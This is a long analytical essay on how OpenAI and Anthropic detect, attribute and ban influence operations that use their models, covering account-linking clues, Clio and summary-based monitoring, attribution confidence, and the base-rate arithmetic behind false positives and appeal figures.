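A search for shared cards and addresses would probably have missed GTG-84006, the Iranian opposition network that used the agent "Viktor". According to Anthropic, the network's operators didn't share account infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination. But they followed the same playbook in every workspace. They also repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract" and referred to the leadership of the MEK, the exile group that Anthropic linked them to. The network wrote "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", the MEK's version of the "Woman, Life, Freedom" slogan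 that most Iranian protesters chanted in 2022. At least four of the people involved worked for official media outlets of the MEK's political front.

These clues are evidence of different things. The slogan would get a high weight in the formula because few Claude users write it, but an independent MEK supporter in Paris might write it too. It is rare because the movement is small, so its rarity isn't evidence of an operation. "Per our contract" would get a low weight because it is common, yet it suggests paid work, which the slogan doesn't. The playbook is the best evidence of the three, because a supporter could pick up a slogan from television but would be unlikely to arrive independently at the same rules for managing accounts and avoiding detection.

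A shared platform complicates the comparison because it adds some of the text itself. Suppose that 2,000 of a provider's million customers use the same agent platform, which adds a standard instruction to all their requests. That instruction has a weight of 6.2 when measured against all customers, which makes the 2,000 look connected, but a weight of zero when measured against only the platform's customers. The provider therefore has to remove the standard text, or compare the platform's customers only with each other, before treating a match as evidence that accounts are connected.

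Anthropic had good evidence that the accounts followed common rules. It thought the work was probably assigned centrally, partly because a committee approved the material, but it had much weaker evidence about who gave the orders and couldn't verify how centralised the control was.

### A network in five countries

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a set of ChatGPT accounts that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. It called the operation "Trolling Stone" because some comments attacked the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone for its article about him. Parts of the activity very likely came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and other parts probably came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, who had a connection to a for-hire operator, prompted in English, while the others mostly prompted in Russian.

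Working hours, prompt language and network location would have divided these accounts into several unrelated groups. OpenAI had other reasons to put them together:

- They worked on the same narrow subject and produced text in Argentine Spanish.
- Their articles appeared on the same Facebook Pages, which posed as Argentine news outlets. Someone had registered all the Pages on 14 and 15 October 2025, and Facebook listed managers for some of them in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.
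- Some accounts generated articles and others generated comments, which then appeared under those articles.
- A Russian-speaking user edited a rebuttal of the Rolling Stone article the day before a website published it. The operation's comments then cited it as if it were independent.
- The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help with instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

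Rudnev's genuine followers might also have written about him from several countries, so the shared subject is weak evidence that the accounts were connected. The instructions are much stronger evidence because they set daily quotas, which independent followers don't normally give each other. They would be stronger still if both accounts had contained the same document, but OpenAI describes two different sets of instructions.

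The standard method could easily have failed here because it looks for accounts that behave alike. An account that translates articles from Russian and one that writes two-line comments may have little in common. The accounts were connected because one's output became material for another. A provider could look for this by checking whether text its model wrote for one customer reappears in another customer's prompt, or whether both customers' texts end up on the same page. OpenAI's description suggests that investigators used the second check, at least partly by hand.

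The operation achieved little on social media, and its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still rated it at the low end of Category Four because several regional news sites in Argentina seem to have published its articles.

### Shared templates, agencies and resellers

Real people sometimes produce the patterns that linking methods look for. Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news sites lead thousands of strangers to post identical messages. Their search for matching hashtag sequences also picked up 404 accounts that used an app called "Backfire Trump", which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated because one app wrote their tweets, but the people behind them could still have been real.

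Prompt templates can have the same effect. If a thousand bloggers copy an instruction from a popular tutorial, that instruction still has a weight of 6.9 among a million accounts. A template can also connect an operation to its operator's other business, as with the Kenyan operator's retail advertising. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that one person did both jobs, but not that the shops were involved in the political work.

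Agencies cause this problem on a larger scale, since a shared account, card or writing style may only identify a common supplier. The same is true of assets that operators buy. In "No Bell", a probably Russian operation that OpenAI also reported in February 2026, a Facebook Page named "Kenya Watchtower" had previously been called "Farmtown5". OpenAI took this as a sign that the operators had acquired the Page from an unrelated supplier. An investigator who assumed that one group had always run it could wrongly blame the current operators for its earlier posts.

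With some grouping methods, one bad link can merge unrelated accounts into a single group. Pacheco and colleagues put two accounts in the same group if any chain of links connects them, even if the two have nothing in common. When they linked Twitter accounts that had used the same usernames, the largest group contained 722 accounts. They had to divide it into 13 smaller groups, which they suspected were separate campaigns by the same people. In an API provider's records, a freelancer who works for two political clients could connect the clients' accounts in the same way.

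Resellers are the hardest case because one account can serve many users. Anthropic found a proxy service with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed the AI labs' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A reseller's accounts may all have similar payment details, addresses and creation dates, but these features identify the reseller rather than its customers. A student who buys cheap access for homework could be using the same account as a propaganda team, so the provider has to sort each account's requests by their content to separate the customers.

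## How does a suspicion become a confirmed case?

A group of similar accounts is only a lead, since a popular template or a reseller can produce one too. Someone at the provider still has to work out what the accounts are for and whether their text ends up in public under false names. OpenAI and Anthropic describe this work in fragments, case by case. Pieced together, the fragments suggest roughly this order:

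| Step | What the providers document | What readers have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| First clue | Sometimes, whether it was a tip or an internal detection | Which system raised the alarm, and why |
| Search for related activity | How many accounts they found | How they searched |
| Human investigation | That authorised staff read suspicious conversations | How many they read, and how many suspicions they drop |
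| Matching with public posts | Screenshots, dates and view counts | How many searches found nothing |
| Attribution | The conclusion and part of the evidence | The rest of the evidence, and how much is enough |
| Ban | That it happened | Usually, when |
| New detection rule | That one exists | What it looks for |
| Sharing of indicators | Some of the indicators, and broadly who received them | What the recipients did with them |

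Investigating an operation and banning its accounts can overlap. In a case where AI agents did much of the hacking, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. A provider can also ban an account without confirming an influence operation, since evading a regional block can be reason enough.

### Sorting conversations in bulk

Clio, the Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations, can supply the first clue. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

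1. Clio records several attributes of each conversation, such as its language, its number of turns and a short summary of what the user wanted.
2. It converts the summaries into embeddings and sorts them with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. There may be thousands of groups.
3. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
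4. Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.
5. An analyst browses the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by another attribute, such as how often Claude refused.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so a provider can afford to do this often.

Anthropic tested how well Clio identified the subjects of 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio chose the right one of 20 broad categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to the test data, because Claude tended to avoid writing convincing harmful conversations. Staff also reviewed real conversations and found that about 3% of those in a typical group didn't clearly belong there.

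These figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, which is much easier than recognising propaganda. In one example from public chat data, Clio filed a request for a caption about small-business videos under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". A propagandist's request for captions would fit the same category as many honest ones.

An analyst can improve the odds by sorting conversations by something other than subject, such as the user's prompting style, or by narrowing the data first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. Staff examined the suspicious groups and removed some accounts. Most of the election activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit even when nobody hides who is behind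 it.

Clio has found coordinated abuse, though the three examples that Tamkin and colleagues give are not influence operations:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules.
- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban people for one such violation, and it removed these accounts because they were coordinated.
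- Several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

The keyword case most resembles an influence operation, because the requests looked suspicious only when viewed together. Some of the abusers varied the format of their requests enough to evade a simple text search, but Clio still grouped the requests by meaning.

For general research, Clio discards small groups of chats to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of "small". This filter could hide an entire operation, so Anthropic turns it off for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace the results back to accounts. These investigations also cover some API traffic, but exclude certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention (a contract under which the provider doesn't store the customer's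 requests and outputs).

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is poor at finding rare behaviour and can't determine what a user intends. They treat the groups it finds as leads for human reviewers, and Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on them.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation usually examines one user in depth. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed it for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and they describe it in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. In their example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, and a reviewer can't tell from one click whether the user is testing the site or defrauding advertisers.

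A model first condenses each exchange, which can be as long as a book, into a summary of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) covering what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single request, so the model can then read them together and write a report on the user's overall activity, with a harm rating and citations of typical exchanges. If a reviewer agrees that the activity looks harmful, they read the cited exchanges. They also read a random sample of the others, because the citations cover only what the model selected as important.

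Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to assess harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues say reviewers found the reports on whole users highly reliable, but they give no figure for these reports, which are harder to grade. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they caught was limited advertising spam, so their work doesn't test the method on influence operations either.

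The method should work well against an operator who does many different jobs from one account, as the one at the Central African radio station did. It would work less well against the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts if Anthropic summarised each one separately. Clio could group those accounts' requests, but it would reveal less about what any one person was doing. Clio analyses samples of past conversations, whereas the monitor that Brown and colleagues built works in real time.

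### Where Anthropic's nine cases came from

For each influence case in its September 2026 report, Anthropic says in a phrase how it found the accounts:

| Credited source | Cases |
|---|---|
| Outside tip | Central African radio, Kenyan political tweets |
| Internal detections | Malaysian election platform, Russian state-media desks |
| Internal or ongoing investigations | French fake newsrooms, Iranian propaganda institutions, Bangladeshi fake news, Iranian exile opposition, Emirati campaign |

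Anthropic doesn't name Clio or any other tool in these nine cases. The term "internal investigations" is especially vague, because such an investigation could begin with an automated alert or with an analyst reading a newspaper. Usage records may therefore have provided the first clue in as few as two of the cases or as many as seven.

A tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which had investigated the radio station's links to Wagner, helped start Anthropic's internal review of the Central African operation, which Anthropic labels GTG-04001. The group's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then linked the operator to Politology, the Russian influence network, and concluded that they were the network's media coordinator in Bangui. The conversations alone might not have established that, since most of the output looked like the work of a local journalist.

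Some of the requests were blatant misuse, though. The operator forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and kept updating files on opposition politicians. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of this had raised an alarm before the tip. Either the monitoring missed it, or there was an alarm that apparently hadn't led to a ban.

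The Kenyan tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed an operator returning to its own platform. This case was much smaller, so it would have been easier to overlook.

### "No Bell" and the missing academic

Social media companies also pass on leads. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI says it began investigating "No Bell", the probably Russian operation in Africa, after hearing from Meta. A ChatGPT user was writing articles and social media posts that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the point was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

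Some of the posts appeared on Facebook Pages posing as African news outlets. OpenAI doesn't say what Meta gave it, but the text of a few posts would have been enough to search for the account that generated them. If that is what happened, investigators started with the published propaganda and traced it to the person who had requested it.

OpenAI then checked the longer articles, many of which appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research register. His portrait had appeared years earlier on a Russian legal networking site, on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The name appeared on 53 articles, and OpenAI found no other credible evidence that Godsin existed.

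Anyone can repeat these checks, so the fake author is one of the best-supported findings in the case. The user's location is harder for outsiders to verify. OpenAI's public evidence for it includes Russian-language instructions that the user attributed to a manager, and Facebook Pages with administrators in Russia and Ukraine.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

Investigators can confirm that an operation has gone public by searching for the model's output online. In the "Fish Food" operation, a ChatGPT user with links to Rybar, the Russian media network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no open connection to Rybar.

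The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. This fits OpenAI's view that the popularity of the account matters most, though six tweets are a tiny sample. ChatGPT wrote all six, so we can't tell from them whether AI made the propaganda more or less persuasive.

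The match between the six accounts' tweets and a batch of ChatGPT output is strong evidence that the tweets came from ChatGPT. Two strangers might write the same slogan, but six accounts are very unlikely to reproduce most of a batch by accident. An investigator also has to check that ChatGPT produced the text before it was posted, because people often paste published text into ChatGPT to have it translated or edited.

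However, the match doesn't show who posted the tweets. The ChatGPT user may have run all six accounts, sent the text to the accounts' owners, or put it in a channel from which sympathisers copied it. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to X, and noticed that the accounts sometimes posted material its models hadn't generated.

There were some hints that the arrangement was organised. On Telegram, four accounts posted comments from another batch, and two of those posts quoted two of the others. The same user also had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including running X and Telegram accounts and "a network of amplifiers". But a list of services for sale is poor evidence that the seller provides them. The user also drafted plans for political campaigns in Africa, one with an annual budget of up to $600,000, and OpenAI found no matching activity on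 the ground. X's login and device records would be better evidence of whether one person ran the six accounts.

A failed search for the model's text proves little, because people edit it before publishing. In "Trolling Stone", the campaign for the alleged cult leader Rudnev, someone removed the em dashes from an article, presumably because readers associate them with AI. Someone did the same in "No Bell" and left a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian news site. A search for exact copies would miss both articles, so investigators also need to search for near matches.

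Newsrooms also edit model output before publishing it, so the published text may not match exactly. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa on X that matched Claude's text exactly, but similar headlines from the Russian news agency RIA Novosti differed slightly. Anthropic couldn't estimate how much of the state outlets' work involved Claude.

### When there is no text to match

The ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement had the propaganda itself made elsewhere, so OpenAI had no output to search for. It compared the user's status reports with what it could find online:

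- One report claimed that the operation had launched a hashtag calling Japan's prime minister a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found the hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October 2025, alongside memes about topics from the report.
- Another described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published dissidents' personal details. The same phrase appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network, in May 2024.
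- A third said that operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported on such rumours in 2023.

The obituary is the weakest of the three matches, because the user could have read about it in the press and taken credit for it. The hashtag is harder to explain that way because hardly anyone had seen it. Most of the videos and posts OpenAI found had few or no views. Someone who knew about the hashtag so early was probably involved or knew somebody who was.

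### How sure is "likely"?

Attribution involves several questions, and a provider may be confident about one while having no answer to another:

| Operation | Where were the operators? | Who ran it? | Who ordered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | "Very likely" Russia | Not established | Not established |
| Data Center Bandwagon | "Likely" China | "Likely" staff of a private technology company | Not established, but the company's clients include provincial governments |
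| Fake local newsrooms | France | LKM Company | Unconfirmed clients |
| Kenyan political tweets | Kenya | One unidentified person | Not established; "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition |
| Anti-Muslim Brotherhood campaign | Not stated | One unnamed person | Linked to UAE officials with "high confidence" |

American intelligence agencies use "likely" for probabilities of 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses the words the same way. "High confidence" normally describes the quality of the evidence. "Consistent with" is weaker, because the same evidence may also fit other explanations. OpenAI uses this phrase in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), where the activity "appeared consistent with" the work of a marketing company.

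Outsiders can't test how often such judgements are right, and sometimes they can't see the best evidence. Anthropic calls the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood "UAE-directed". The public evidence includes the doctrine file meant for senior Emirati officials, but a contractor hoping to impress them might write the same thing. Anthropic may have stronger evidence that it chose not to publish.

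OpenAI applied two different standards in its June 2026 report. An X account from the Tech and Tariffs campaign had posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation also used. OpenAI called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", which is sensible because anyone can copy an image.

OpenAI was bolder about the X accounts that claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of them seemed to have posted text from its models, so OpenAI relied on their behavior. They repeatedly shared the campaign's posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it were all new and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that both groups were likely part of the same network, though this evidence is much weaker than six matching tweets.

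### New rules and shared indicators

After a ban, the provider can use what its investigators learned to improve its automatic detection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the example of a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort at least 17 organisations. Anthropic began building a classifier for such activity and a second detection method for its routine monitoring. It reports taking similar steps after several of its influence cases but does not publish the detection rules, presumably to keep them from operators.

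It does publish some indicators, which for the Malaysian platform include domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts. X can look up the accounts, a hosting company can check the servers, and another model provider can search its own records for the domains. OpenAI told the authorities about both of its October 2026 cases, according to Bot Mutiny.

Shared information can also expand a case. When Anthropic investigated North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences, it found many of the accounts through public reporting and then found more by privately exchanging information with other organisations.

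These exchanges make the companies' findings less independent than they may seem. Meta banned the Facebook Pages in "No Bell" and OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account, but OpenAI was looking because Meta had told it to. OpenAI's records added new evidence, such as the instructions from the user's manager, but they don't show that OpenAI would have found the operation without Meta's help.

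## How often would detection flag innocent users?

Nobody outside the companies knows how often OpenAI or Anthropic mistakes an innocent customer for an influence operator, because their reports give no error rate for this. But operators are probably so rare among a big provider's users that most of the people an automated detector flagged on its own would be innocent. Further checks help, but less than you might expect, because innocent people who look suspicious in one way often look suspicious in others too.

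### Two thousand accounts in 100 million

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and 2,000 of them belong to influence operations. These numbers are illustrative, since no provider has published real ones. The base rate (the share of all accounts that belong to operations) is then 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the operators' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 1,800 operators' accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, which are its false positives. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that really belong to operations, would be 1,800 out of about 101,800, or 1.8%. In general:

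precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, h is the share of operators' accounts that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent accounts that it flags.

When b is this small, f affects precision far more than h does. Catching every operator would raise the precision only to 2%. To reach 99% precision while still catching 90% of operators, the detector could wrongly flag only 18 of 100 million accounts. The precision also depends heavily on the guessed base rate. If operators had 20,000 accounts instead of 2,000, it would be about 15%.

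Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides this problem. A detector that never flagged anyone would judge 99.998% of these accounts correctly. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists what platforms told the EU about their automated moderation. YouTube's system for users' content was 98.9% accurate, but it caught only 0.15% of violations, if YouTube reported the figure correctly.

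### Why a second check helps less than it should

A provider could run a second check on the flagged accounts. Suppose it keeps 90% of the operators' accounts and only 1% of the innocent ones. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, 1,620 operators' accounts and 1,000 innocent ones remain flagged, and precision rises to 62%. A third independent check of the same quality would raise it above 99%.

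Real checks rarely make independent mistakes, because the innocent people who set off the first one aren't a random sample of users. Many might be exiles, translators or campaign staff, and whatever made them look suspicious the first time may do so again. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 innocent users belong to such groups, and that the second check keeps half of them:

| What the second check keeps | Operators' accounts left | Innocent accounts left | Precision |
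|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all innocent users | 1,620 | 1,000 | 62% |
| Half of the 20,000 lookalikes, 1% of the others | 1,620 | 10,800 | 13% |
| Half of all innocent users | 1,620 | 50,000 | 3% |

A provider that tested the second check on ordinary customers would measure the 1% rate and expect the result in the first row. To learn which row applies, it would have to test the second check on people the first check had already flagged.

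The same problem affects the method that Silva and colleagues used to find coordinated accounts on social media. Their best version multiplies the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, so two similarities with a p-value of 0.01 become 0.0001. This overstates the evidence when the similarities are related, since two fans of the same football club would naturally share both hashtags and links. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the combined values aren't calibrated probabilities, though they can help rank accounts.

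The number of comparisons also makes false flags more likely. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and the smallest p-value the method can give for one kind of evidence is about one in 100,000. Up to 5 million pairs could reach that value by chance.

Evidence from outside the provider's records is more likely to be independent. An exile's VPN or a translator's choice of languages wouldn't explain why the model's output appears on X under several apparently unconnected names. But this evidence can also mislead. A speechwriter for six politicians in the same party might use one API account to write matching posts for all of them.

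### Fifty tweets for a minister

Political deception can closely resemble ordinary marketing, as it did in the case of a Kenyan operator whom Anthropic labels GTG-54004. The operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags for each batch of 50 tweets. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election and targeted the politician Rigathi Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta.

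The same person used the same template to produce retail advertising under the name "Elkins Marketer". That advertising was also supposed to look spontaneous, so even the request to hide the coordination doesn't distinguish the two jobs, which differed mainly in subject.

A detector that looked for the template would therefore flag someone who only promoted shops. If it also required a political subject, it might still flag a minister's press office that drafts 50 tweets for supporters to post under their own names. The provider would have to know who was going to post the tweets, and some posters can be hard to class as genuine or fake. Anthropic describes both fake accounts and local influencers in this network, and says that agencies in Kenya commonly pay influencers to manipulate public debate. Paid influencers are real people, but their readers don't know about the payment.

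If Anthropic's detections for this operation rely mostly on the template, they could flag other marketers who copied it. These marketers may not be entirely innocent, since passing off an advertisement as a customer's opinion is also deceptive. But promoting a shop this way isn't an influence operation, and a provider that counted these marketers as operators would inflate its success rate.

### Activists, exiles and translators

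Lawful campaigns also coordinate. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) points out that activists typically coordinate but are authentic. A charity might ask a model for 50 versions of a letter to members of parliament, one for each supporter to sign. This request is almost the same as the Kenyan operator's, and the provider can't see that 50 people agreed to sign.

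Exiles have good reasons to hide who and where they are. The surveillance section of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an Iranian unit that used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. An Iranian dissident abroad who knows this might use a VPN, write under several names and ask a model to disguise their style. Anthropic banned an Iranian opposition network whose operators did similar things and may have used the same slogans.

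Translators and people writing in a second language are a problem mainly because there are so many of them. Suppose that 80% of the operators' accounts in the invented example, and 5% of all others, use prompts in one language to request text in another. Flagging every account that does this would catch 1,600 operators' accounts and 5 million others. The signal makes an account 16 times as likely to belong to an operation, but the odds are still worse than one in 3,000. A political translator might also work for two rival parties in the same week and so resemble an agency that sells propaganda to both sides.

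Researchers who study influence operations can exactly match an operation's behavioural signature. An analyst who pastes a leaked doctrine file into Claude and asks for a summary sends the same text as the people who wrote it. Someone would have to read the surrounding requests to clear the analyst, though those requests would probably be enough.

Operations also attract sincere supporters. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* describes how operations draw on real online crowds, mixing organised and spontaneous activity. A supporter who likes one of the posts may paste it into a chatbot and ask for their own version. A search for related text could then link that person to the operators.

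### Captions for Russian state television

Sometimes the disagreement is about whether the customer did anything covert at all. In the case Anthropic labels GTG-24015, it banned four accounts whose users produced material for Russian state media. Their work ranged from open propaganda to hidden influence:

- An employee of a state-owned outlet wrote screen captions, voiceovers and headlines, using material from Russian newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service. At least one piece went on air.
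- A contractor wrote articles for Sputnik's Spanish service and also supplied a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent.
- A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news and polls into Russian articles, which several outlets then repeated as if they had confirmed them. This user also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

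Unlike readers of the Telegram channel, viewers who see the captions on a Russian state channel aren't deceived about the source, even if the captions are false. The contractor's requests for the two outlets might look identical, because the difference lies in where the text appeared and what readers knew about the publisher.

The providers define influence operations differently. OpenAI requires deception and says that the people behind an operation hide their "true identity or intentions". Anthropic's definition covers attempts to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically while concealing" their origin, so it could include propaganda issued under the publisher's own name. The narrower definition used here, which requires a hidden organiser, would cover the Telegram channel and the staged confirmations but not the captions alone.

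State funding can't establish that an account belongs to an influence operation either. Someone at Deutsche Welle, which the German government funds, might also use a model to write captions from official statements. Anthropic describes the Russian outlets as sanctioned, which may be reason enough to refuse them service whatever they write. A ban that is correct because of sanctions can still be a false positive for influence operations, and two auditors who use different definitions would calculate different error rates from the same four accounts.

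### Error rates on Twitter

Studies of social media offer the best measurements of how often coordination detectors confuse operators with ordinary groups. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) compared four ordinary groups (members of the US Congress, British MPs, academics and randomly chosen users) with ten campaigns that Twitter had linked to states. Its classifier used features such as how often members of a group retweeted each other, or posted the same link within a minute, to classify the group's activity as part of an operation or not.

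These are the results when it judged a week of activity at a time:

| Campaigns in the test | Operations : ordinary groups | Precision | Share of operation activity caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 5 : 15 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Seen in training | 2 : 18 | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| New | 5 : 15 | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| New | 2 : 18 | 28.3% | 71.5% |

The classifier was excellent at recognising campaigns it had already seen but poor at judging new ones, which suggests that providers may detect returning operators more reliably than unknown ones. Its precision on new campaigns fell by more than half when operations became rarer. By a rough calculation, it wrongly flagged about a quarter of ordinary activity. At that rate, if one in 50,000 cases were a real operation, fewer than one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

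Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook an ordinary group for an operation. On three of those days, politicians were reacting to the State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency, or Remembrance Sunday in Britain. A model provider could see something similar if hundreds of political offices asked for statements on the same speech within an hour. The other seven days had no such explanation and relatively little coordinated activity, so a provider couldn't avoid these mistakes just by ignoring big events.

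A high catch rate doesn't show how often a detector flags innocent users. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) found in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* that an average of 74% of the accounts in known campaigns engaged in simple coordinated tweeting or retweeting. Calculating precision also requires knowing how many honest accounts do the same and how common campaigns are.

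Researchers seldom know which accounts took part in an influence operation. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) says this lack of "ground truth" makes validation difficult, although its own data on a Russian operation included labels. Vargas and colleagues relied on Twitter's labels. If Twitter had removed an innocent account, a detector that flagged the same account would be scored as correct.

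### Bans and appeals

Some social media companies publish the precision of their moderation. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, up to 100 million of every 100 billion posts would be wrongly removed. Of the content Meta removed, more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram was correctly removed, so up to about one removal in eight on Instagram was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that false positives more than doubled at one point in the following quarter.

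Meta estimates precision by having people check a sample of its decisions, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. A model provider could do the same with accounts it has flagged. Meta's numbers cover many kinds of forbidden content, so we can infer little from them about influence operations.

Self-reported figures also deserve some suspicion. Trujillo and colleagues collected precision figures ranging from 86% for YouTube's user content to 99.8% for X. But X reported to an EU database that it had made practically all the decisions it listed without automation and on the day users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

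Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals but no precision figure. The table combines data from Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) and Anthropic's updates from February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. The last column is calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
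| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year and overturned about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or both. Bulk registrations of fraudulent accounts could explain much of the rise in bans, but Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason. Its 2026 updates explicitly include violations of its terms and regional restrictions, which earlier updates don't mention.

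The 42,000 overturned bans amount to 0.4% of all bans in that period. The true error rate is probably higher, because many innocent people never appeal. It is probably lower than 11%, which would mean about 1.2 million mistaken bans, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than spammers do. Anthropic's reviewers can also wrongly uphold or overturn a ban. These figures don't show how many of the banned users were suspected of running influence operations, or how many of those were innocent.

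OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI's EU report on 2024 has a section on "accuracy and possible rate of error", which says that trained staff usually review the violations that lead to a ban but gives no error rate for them. *OpenAI's 2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions safeguards against wrong decisions, also without a rate. It explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figures overstate how many accounts were lost.

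EU law may produce better data on how often detection flags innocent users. According to Pinsent Masons, ChatGPT's search service must now undergo annual independent audits, and regulators can demand data to check its compliance. These rules might not cover the API or decisions about influence operations.

Individual complaints don't show how often detection flags innocent users. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, the Hacker News user alpinisme wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company lost access to Claude at once. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a ChatGPT customer described a ban and an unanswered appeal. Neither complaint is confirmed, and neither user mentioned being accused of propaganda. OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports don't describe any case in which the company banned someone as an influence operator and later cleared them.

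### Warnings, reviews, bans and accusations

The precision a provider needs depends on what it does to flagged users. Suppose that banning one innocent user is as bad as leaving N operators' accounts alone. Then banning everyone on a list does more good than harm only if the precision is above N / (N + 1). This threshold is 50% for N = 1, 90% for N = 9, and 99% for N = 99. The list with 62% precision would justify bans only if banning an innocent user were at most 1.6 times as bad as leaving an operator's account alone.

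A warning does little harm to an innocent user, so a provider can send one on weaker evidence. OpenAI has an automated system that tracks violations and warns users that they could lose their accounts. But a warning also prompts a real operator to be more careful, so it is a poor response to a suspected influence operation.

Manual review doesn't interrupt the user's work, although a stranger may read their conversations. The main burden on the provider is time. At half an hour per account, reviewing the 101,800 accounts from the first check would take about 51,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 30 people, compared with about 1,300 hours for the 2,620 left after an independent second check. An additional automated check can therefore be worthwhile even if it is far too unreliable to justify bans.

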